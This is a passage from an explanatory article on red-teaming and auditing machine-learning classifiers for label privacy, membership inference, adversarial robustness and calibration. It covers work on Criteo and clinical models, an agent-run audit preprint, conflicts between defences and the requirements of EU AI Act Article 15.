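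A click label has only one wrong value, so a tester would instead replace some labels with the results of coin tosses. Doing this to 1,000 of Criteo's 800,000 training records would add about 470 false clicks to roughly 24,000 real ones, an increase of 2%. That may not hurt the model much, but the data has to be altered before training, which can take a lot of engineering in a large advertising system.

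### What the released labels add

Busa-Fekete, Muñoz Medina and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Privacy Mechanisms via Label Inference Attacks*, measured reconstruction advantage, the improvement in an attacker's guesses after seeing a protected version of the labels. The baseline is again the best guess from the features. For randomised response, they derived the exact value. If a person's features give them a probability η of clicking, and π is the probability of flipping a label, then

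advantage = min(η, 1 − η) − π,

or zero if η is below π or above 1 − π. With π at 0.25, the advantage is 0.25 for someone as likely to click as not. For someone with a 3% chance of clicking, it is zero, as in the example of 10,000 people. In one of the researchers' datasets, the average advantage at an ε of 1 was 0.00095, while the general limit for that ε is 0.46.

An attacker can learn something even when the advantage is zero. In the same example, a recorded "click" raises the probability that the person really clicked from 3% to 8.5%. The best guess is still "no click", but a lender looking for people in financial trouble might find the list useful. Busa-Fekete and colleagues therefore also use a multiplicative measure, the change in the logarithm of the odds. The odds here rise from 0.031 to 0.093, a factor of 3, so the measure is ln 3, which equals ε. With randomised response, the measure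 cannot exceed ε.

The two measures can differ widely for label aggregation, a method still common in advertising that puts people into random groups and releases only the share of clicks in each group. If a group has eight people, each with a 3% chance of clicking, there is about a 78% chance that nobody clicks, in which case the released figure reveals all eight labels. The average advantage can still be small, because "no click" was already the obvious guess, but the multiplicative measure is infinite. In the researchers' experiments, randomised response and other differentially private methods matched or beat plain aggregation at most or all privacy levels, for models of equal accuracy.

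This audit works best when the auditor can calculate the probability of each released output under each possible label. That is easy for a flipped label or a group total, but not for a classifier after a long training run. The audit also depends on a good estimate of η for each person, which the researchers got from a classifier trained without protection.

### Meta's observational audit

*Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues, 2026) presents a test developed at Meta that works on a finished classifier and needs no changes to the training data.

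1. Train the target classifier as usual, on the real labels.
2. Take a reference model trained on other data from nearly the same source. For Criteo, the researchers trained the reference model on one day's records and the target on the next day's.
3. For each training record in the test, ask the reference model for the probability of a click, and draw a substitute label with that probability. If the answer is 2%, the substitute is "click" one time in 50.
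4. Toss a coin for each record. Show the attacker the features with the real label if it lands heads, or with the substitute if it lands tails.
5. Let the attacker query both models and guess which kind of label each record has. The attacker may skip any record.
6. Convert the number of correct guesses into a lower bound on ε.

If the substitutes are realistic, an attacker without the target classifier can only guess. With the classifier, the attacker can look for labels in which it is more confident than the reference model. The score for each record is

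(target's probability for the label shown − reference model's probability for it) × (1 − reference model's probability for it)².

Suppose the target model predicts a 10% chance of a click and the reference model predicts 2%. The score is 0.08 × 0.98² = 0.077 if the attacker sees "click" and −0.08 × 0.02² ≈ −0.00003 if the attacker sees "no click". The attacker guesses only about the records whose scores are furthest from zero, so on click data nearly all the useful guesses concern records shown with a "click". If each label had a 3% chance of being a click regardless of the features, the real label and the substitute would be the same for 94% of records, and no attacker could tell the two labels apart for those records.

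The table shows the average ε measured on Criteo with 200,000 test records. LP-2ST is a two-stage version of LP-1ST that uses the model from the first stage to guide the noise in the second. PATE is the teacher method without the part designed for images.

| Guaranteed ε | LP-1ST | LP-2ST | PATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | 1.37 | 1.52 | 1.60 |
| 8 | 1.29 | 1.46 | 1.48 |
| 4 | 1.22 | 1.24 | 1.28 |
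| 2 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

On CIFAR-10, the measured ε for PATE-FM was 2.42 without a guarantee, 2.22 with a guaranteed ε of 10, and 0.79 with a guaranteed ε of 1. The measured values are below the guaranteed ones, as they should be if the proofs and the code are correct, and they fall as the guarantee gets stricter.

The model in the first row has no protection, so its ε has no limit, yet the audit measured only 1.4 to 1.6. The audit barely distinguishes this model from one with a guaranteed ε of 8. A measured value of 1.3 is therefore poor evidence that a model is as private as one with a guaranteed ε of 1.3.

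The measured values may also be slightly too high. Kalemaj and colleagues tried 100 different numbers of guesses and reported the highest ε, which chance could have inflated. When they fixed the number of guesses in advance on CIFAR-10, the result for PATE-FM without a guarantee fell from 2.42 to 2.26.

The audit requires few resources. A company that keeps training its model on new data can use an earlier version as the reference model, and an outside auditor can run the audit without controlling the training. The code is part of PrivacyGuard, the toolkit that Melis and colleagues described.

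### Are the substitutes good enough?

The audit assumes that nobody could tell the substitutes from the real labels without the target classifier. Suppose the reference model learned from Monday's records that 3% of people click on a certain advertisement, but on Tuesday 6% did. A "click" in the test is then twice as likely to be real as substituted. An attacker who guesses "real" for every click is right two-thirds of the time, which converts to an ε of ln 2, or 0.69. In this example, all of that comes from the change in click rate and none from leakage. The audit measured about the same ε on Criteo for models with a guaranteed ε of 2.

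Kalemaj and colleagues proved a version of their result that allows for imperfect substitute labels. It uses τ, the largest difference between the real and substitute label probabilities for any record. For a click label, τ is the reference model's largest error in click probability. The allowance for this error is so conservative that the result is hard to use. In tests on artificial data, the measured ε was close to zero once τ reached 0.01, or one percentage point.

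They therefore set τ to zero for Criteo and CIFAR-10. They argue that if the reference model is the best predictor an attacker could train, the attacker cannot notice its errors. An experiment on artificial data supports this, since substitutes from a simple reference model gave nearly the same results as substitutes drawn from the true probabilities. But that model suited the artificial data unusually well, and nobody knows the true click probabilities for Criteo. The results on Criteo and CIFAR-10 were also similar to those of a membership attack on the same models. On a collection of tweets, the audit measured 2.34, one membership attack 2.52 and another 0.72.

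The target classifier may predict better than the reference model. On Criteo, the target was trained on records from the same day as those in the test, while the reference model was trained on records from the day before. Any change in people's behaviour between the two days would help an attacker who can query the target, even if the target had memorised nothing.

A red team can check for this by running the same game on held-out records from the same day as the target's training data. The labels of these records can't have leaked, so the measured ε should be near zero. If it is 0.5, the attacker is exploiting errors in the reference model, and the team needs a better reference model before it can interpret the main result.

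### Labels in shared gradients

Sometimes the attacker takes part in the training. A publisher may hold the features while an advertiser knows who bought the product, and neither wants to share its data. In split learning, they train one network together. For each record, the publisher runs the first layers and sends the results, a list of numbers h, to the advertiser. The advertiser runs the remaining layers, compares the prediction with the label, and sends back the gradient of the loss with respect to h, which the publisher needs to adjust its layers.

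That gradient can reveal the label. Suppose the advertiser's part of the network is a single formula like the spam filter's, with weights w applied to h. The gradient is then (p − y) × w, where p is the predicted probability and y is the label. If p is 0.03 and the weights are 2 and −1, the publisher receives 0.03 × (2, −1), or (0.06, −0.03), when the person didn't buy. When the person did, it receives −0.97 × (2, −1), or (−1.94, 0.97), which points the opposite way and is about 32 times as long. The publisher can spot the few large gradients pointing the other way without knowing the weights. With more layers on the advertiser's side, the direction also depends on the record, so the two groups are harder to separate.

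The advertiser can add noise to the gradients to satisfy label differential privacy. Wu and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Sun and others in which the party that held the features could still infer the labels with an AUC of 0.75, even though ε was only 0.5.

The AUC of 0.75 has the same problem as the simple prediction attack, because the features alone may predict the label fairly well. AUC compares a person who bought the product with one who didn't. Swapping their labels changes two labels, so an ε of 0.5 allows the probability of any output to change by a factor of at most e^(2 × 0.5), or e. If the features carried no information, the AUC could be at most e / (1 + e), or 0.73. Some of the 0.75 must therefore come from the features, provided that δ is zero and the guarantee covers every gradient sent during training. If the guarantee covers each exchange of gradients separately, the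 total ε is larger and the gradients could account for the whole 0.75. To measure the gradients' contribution, a red team needs a second AUC for the same records, from an attacker who has the features and labelled data from elsewhere but no gradients.

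## One clinical model tested on several fronts at once

A hospital's classifier can be vulnerable to altered inputs, unreliable on new patients and prone to leaking its training records all at once. In the July 2026 preprint *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade put four tests of a clinical model into one written specification and had AI agents carry it out. Eniolade argues that most hospital teams lack the statistical expertise, software or time for such an audit.

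Eniolade trained three types of model on each of two datasets, giving six models to audit. The models trained on the first dataset predict whether a breast tumour is malignant, using 30 measurements of cells from each of 569 samples. Those trained on the second predict whether a patient in intensive care will die in hospital, using eight features, such as heart rate, temperature and age, from about 70,000 records at one hospital in Boston. The three types are an undefended logistic regression, a random forest (many decision trees that vote) with corrected probabilities, and boosted trees (built in sequence) trained partly on adversarial examples.

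The audit gives each model four scores between 0 and 1.

1. **One-step attack.** The agent alters 100 test records with the fast gradient sign method. The score is 1 minus the fall in AUC.
2. **Membership inference.** The agent trains four shadow models and guesses which records were in the training data. The score is 1 − 2 × (accuracy − 0.5).
3. **Calibration.** The agent compares predicted risks with what happened to the patients. The score is 1 minus 12 times the average error.
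4. **Distance to the decision boundary.** The agent moves 50 records towards the nearest record of the other class, 0.05 at a time, until the prediction changes. The score is the average number of steps, up to 100, divided by 100.

The total is a weighted sum:

total = 100 × (0.35 × one-step + 0.25 × membership + 0.20 × calibration + 0.20 × boundary).

A total of 80 or more gives the verdict "PRODUCTION", 65 to below 80 gives "CONDITIONAL", and below 65 gives "NOT RECOMMENDED". The table shows Eniolade's own reference results.

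| Model | One-step | Membership | Calibration | Boundary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour, logistic regression | 0.004 | 0.991 | 0.622 | 0.974 | 56.84 |
| Tumour, random forest | 0.521 | 1.000 | 0.399 | 1.000 | 71.21 |
| Tumour, boosted trees | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.544 | 0.999 | 90.41 |
| Intensive care, logistic regression | 0.767 | 0.965 | 0.000 | 0.232 | 55.60 |
| Intensive care, random forest | 0.324 | 1.000 | 0.748 | 0.416 | 59.60 |
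| Intensive care, boosted trees | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.446 | 0.440 | 77.71 |

### How the agents did

Three agents audited each variant three times, which makes 54 runs. They could use up to 40 commands per run.

| Agent | Runs completed correctly | Average commands | Cost of 18 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 18 | 4.7 | $12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 of 18 | 10.4 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 11 of 18 | 16.9 | $27 |

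GPT-4o ended five runs without writing a report and submitted one empty file. In another run, it got all four scores right but combined them into a total of 34.84 instead of 56.84. With only 18 runs, its true completion rate could be anywhere from 39% to 80%. The version tested dates from November 2024, so its failures are a poor guide to current agents.

The agents followed a specification that described every attack step by step, with its settings and formulas, so they did not have to plan the audit themselves. Agents that had to work out their own attacks in AutoAdvExBench broke at most 37% of real defences. Eniolade also marked each run by how closely it matched the reference results, so an agent that corrected a flaw in the specification could have lost marks.

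The scoring system has little independent support. Eniolade is the preprint's only author, and the weights and thresholds come from a companion preprint, also by Eniolade, that has had no independent peer review.

### Problems with the four tests

A one-step attack is weak, and this one is weaker still because the agent calculates gradients on a substitute, a logistic regression fitted to 30% of the training data. Both sets of boosted trees got a perfect score. Eniolade acknowledges that the audit can't show whether they resisted the attack or whether the substitute's gradients were useless against them. The substitute did work on the random forests, whose AUC fell by 0.48 and 0.68. But Eniolade had trained the boosted trees against this same attack, and Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained against a one-step attack could still fail against projected gradient descent (PGD). An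 attack that uses only the model's predicted labels, such as HopSkipJump, needs no substitute and would be a better check.

The formula is also lenient. A perfect model reduced to guessing by an attack, with its AUC falling from 1.0 to 0.5, still scores 0.5. Eniolade describes such a model as scoring near zero, which doesn't match the formula. With perfect scores on the other tests, its total would be 82.5, enough for "PRODUCTION".

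Units of measurement cause another problem. The attack can change each tumour measurement by 0.15 in its original units. Average smoothness in this dataset runs from about 0.05 to 0.16 and average area from about 140 to 2,500, so a change of 0.15 is larger than the whole range of smoothness but trivial for area. The attacked records may therefore describe tumours that could not exist. In the boundary test, the steps are too small. A hundred steps of 0.05 cover a distance of only 5, and two tumours can easily differ by more than that in area alone, so most of the walks on tumour data probably ended before they got near the boundary. That would explain how one model could score 0.974 for distance to the boundary and 0.004 against a one-step attack.

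The membership score uses average accuracy, which hides the most exposed patients. The hypothetical attack described earlier, which identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about the rest, would give a model a score of 0.999. Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, proposed reporting a privacy risk score for each record alongside the average. This score estimates how likely the record is to have been in the training data, so testers can use it to find the patients at greatest risk.

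The audit may also choose its non-members wrongly. The specification takes them from a fifth of the training data. A fifth of the 455 tumour training records is 91, about the number of non-members Eniolade reports, while the separate test set has 114 records. If the models learned from all 455 records, the supposed non-members were members too, and no attack could have told the groups apart. That would explain membership scores between 0.965 and 1.000. Taking the non-members from the test set would fix the error.

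Calibration measures whether predicted risks match actual frequencies. Suppose a model gives 80 patients a risk of 10%, and 10 of them (12.5%) die. It gives another 20 patients a risk of 60%, and 9 of them (45%) die. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of patients:

0.80 × 0.025 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.05.

The calibration score is then 1 − 12 × 0.05, or 0.4. The audit uses ten such groups. For the tumour models, only 114 patients are divided among them, so chance alone would produce some gaps.

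The audit tests calibration only on data from the same source as the training data, so it can't detect distribution shift. If a model were used in a unit where twice as many patients die, its predicted risks would probably be too low, but its calibration score from the original unit would stay the same.

### Two models with the same total

A weighted total can hide one serious failure. The table applies Eniolade's weights to two invented models.

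| Test | Model A's score | Points | Model B's score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step attack | 0.80 | 28 | 1.00 | 35 |
| Membership inference | 0.80 | 20 | 0.20 | 5 |
| Calibration | 0.80 | 16 | 1.00 | 20 |
| Boundary | 0.80 | 16 | 1.00 | 20 |
| Total | | 80 | | 80 |

Both models get the verdict "PRODUCTION". Model B's membership score of 0.20 means an attacker is right 90% of the time about whether a record was in the training data, which could reveal a patient's diagnosis.

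Eniolade's two logistic regressions have totals only 1.24 points apart, but their owners would need to fix different problems. The tumour model fails almost completely under the one-step attack, while the intensive-care model withstands it fairly well but scores zero for calibration.

The weights also determine how much each harm counts relative to the others. A model loses five points if a membership attacker's accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, the same as if its AUC under attack falls by 0.14. A hospital may not consider these equally bad. It can instead set a minimum for each test and use the total, if at all, only to compare models that meet every minimum.

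### When one repair causes another problem

Adversarial training can make membership inference easier. Song, Shokri and Mittal tested this in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, using networks trained to withstand small pixel changes. On CIFAR-10, the best membership attack was right 57.4% of the time against an ordinary network and 75.7% against an adversarially trained one.

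The defended network classified 96.1% of its training images correctly after an attack, but only 46.6% of new images. Someone could therefore attack an image, guess "member" if the network still classified it correctly, and be right

(96.1% + 53.4%) / 2 ≈ 74.7%

of the time. Because adversarial training protects the *training* images, it gives each of them more influence on the network, and the protection carries over poorly to new images.

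All six defences in the study increased the risk, sometimes only slightly. One raised the attack's accuracy on photographs of clothing from 57.1% to 58.8%. Eniolade's adversarially trained trees had almost perfect membership scores, but this is weak evidence that the trees are an exception, because of the doubt about the non-members.

A combined score can rise while privacy gets worse. Under Eniolade's formula, the CIFAR-10 result would lower the membership score from 0.85 to 0.49, which would take nine points off the total. If the same training raised the one-step score from 0.2 to 0.7, it would add 17.5 points, and the total would still rise by more than eight points.

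Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, found a related conflict in face recognition, but they measured a different kind of leak. In model inversion, an attacker uses the network and an image generator to reconstruct the face of a person the network can recognise. Torp and colleagues trained networks to rely more on the faint, easily altered patterns behind adversarial examples. They slightly changed a photograph of one person until the network classified it as someone else, then trained the network to give that wrong answer, along with ordinary photographs to keep it accurate. The share of reconstructions that another network could identify fell from 84% to 6.5%, but the defence made the networks easier to fool with small changes.

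Reconstruction and membership inference can give opposite results for the same network. Torp and colleagues trained a network on faces with randomly shuffled names. It memorised 99.6% of the training labels but classified only 0.1% of new images correctly. The reconstructions failed, yet an attacker who knew the shuffled names could have identified almost every training image by checking whether the network gave the shuffled name. Reconstruction depends on what the network has learned about a person's general appearance, so it can succeed without revealing any particular photograph. Reconstruction matters most when each class is a person, since an image of a typical "malignant" tumour doesn't identify anyone.

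The loss of robustness may also matter less than it seems. At the usual limit of 8/255, every network that Torp and colleagues compared, including the undefended ones, had a robust accuracy of zero. They found differences only with much smaller changes. For example, one existing privacy defence reduced successful reconstructions from 88% to 19%, but it also reduced accuracy under changes of up to 0.0005 from 90% to zero. That limit is about an eighth of the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. An owner whose undefended network already fails at 8/255 might therefore lose little by using such a defence.

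Adding differential privacy to a robust model can cause further conflicts. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) tested 700 combinations of defences on CIFAR-10. They list three pairings of an adversarial defence with differential privacy, and at least one measure got worse in each. The order of the defences also mattered. When they also used adversarial training, removing unusual training records worked better before adding a watermark (a hidden mark that proves ownership) than after.

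Some of the smaller conflicts may be due to chance. Sharma and colleagues count a change of more than 2% as interference, but elsewhere they treat differences of up to 3% between repeated runs as normal. The conflict with differential privacy isn't inevitable, since Torp and colleagues cite work showing that differentially private models can also be robust.

### Running a combined test

A red team should begin by identifying who might attack the model and how it might fail without an attack. For the intensive-care model, an attacker might be able to change a patient's recorded blood pressure but not their age, and the new value would have to be medically possible. Another attacker might have a list of patients and want to know which were in the training data. Even without an attacker, the model might fail if the hospital uses it at a second site. Each of these cases needs its own threat model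 or test data, and its own minimum acceptable result.

The work can then proceed in this order.

1. **Prepare the data.** Before training, set aside randomly chosen records as non-members. Get labelled records from the second site.
2. **Check the tests.** Make sure each attack succeeds on an undefended or badly overfitted model.
3. **Test the finished model.** Start with quick attacks, then use stronger ones on whatever survives. Save every command and result.
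4. **Repair and repeat.** After any change to the model, run all the tests again, including those for problems the repair wasn't meant to affect.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free software library that began at IBM, can do much of the third step. A tester connects the trained model to the library once and can then run PGD, HopSkipJump or a membership attack on it. In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) compared 11 such libraries and judged this one the most comprehensive for security, with some coverage of privacy. They found that none of the 11 could test how a defence against one risk affects a different kind of risk, so they built one that can. Their library includes PGD and the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) and covers eight risks, but not distribution shift, so the team still needs records from the second site to test for that.

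Testers should allow time for software that doesn't work. Sharma and colleagues started with 35 published defences, of which 11 had no public code. Of the 20 image defences with official code, six had faults the researchers couldn't fix. Testers also need complete logs. Eniolade's logs recorded only totals for each run, so the explanations for GPT-4o's failures are guesses. A short script that recalculated the total from the four scores would have caught GPT-4o's arithmetic error.

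The report should give each result separately. The figures below are invented.

| Test | Conditions | Result | Hospital's limit | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered records | Two vital signs changed within plausible limits, up to 500 queries per patient | 9% of high-risk patients fell below the alert threshold | At most 5% | No |
| Second hospital, ranking | 2,000 patients | AUC of 0.81, against 0.86 at the first hospital | At least 0.80 | Yes |
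| Second hospital, calibration | Patients with a predicted risk near 10% | 17% died | Within 3 points | No |
| Membership | LiRA with 128 shadow models, 0.1% false positive rate | 0.4% of members found | At most 0.5% | Yes |

The hospital might recalibrate the model for the second site by raising all the predicted risks without changing their ranking of patients. The AUC would stay at 0.81, but more patients would cross a fixed alert threshold. An attacker might then need larger changes to keep a patient below the threshold, so the result in the first row would be out of date.

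### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level, and to remain so throughout their use. Providers must state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions. The system must cope as well as possible with errors and faults. Where appropriate, providers must also guard against poisoned training data, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. A combined test like this one covers much of the article, but not poisoning.

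These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a law in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported. The earlier date is for uses listed in the Act itself, such as triage of emergency patients, and the later one is for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, including many medical devices.

Article 15 doesn't specify which attacks to run, how large a change to allow or what result counts as a pass. The Act leaves these details to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting. When the European Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, no harmonised standard specified these tests, and the Commission cited the delay in producing standards as a main reason. Without such a standard, a provider has to choose its own tests and justify them. A single score of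 80 out of 100 would be poor evidence of compliance, because it doesn't show how the system did against each kind of attack listed in Article 15.
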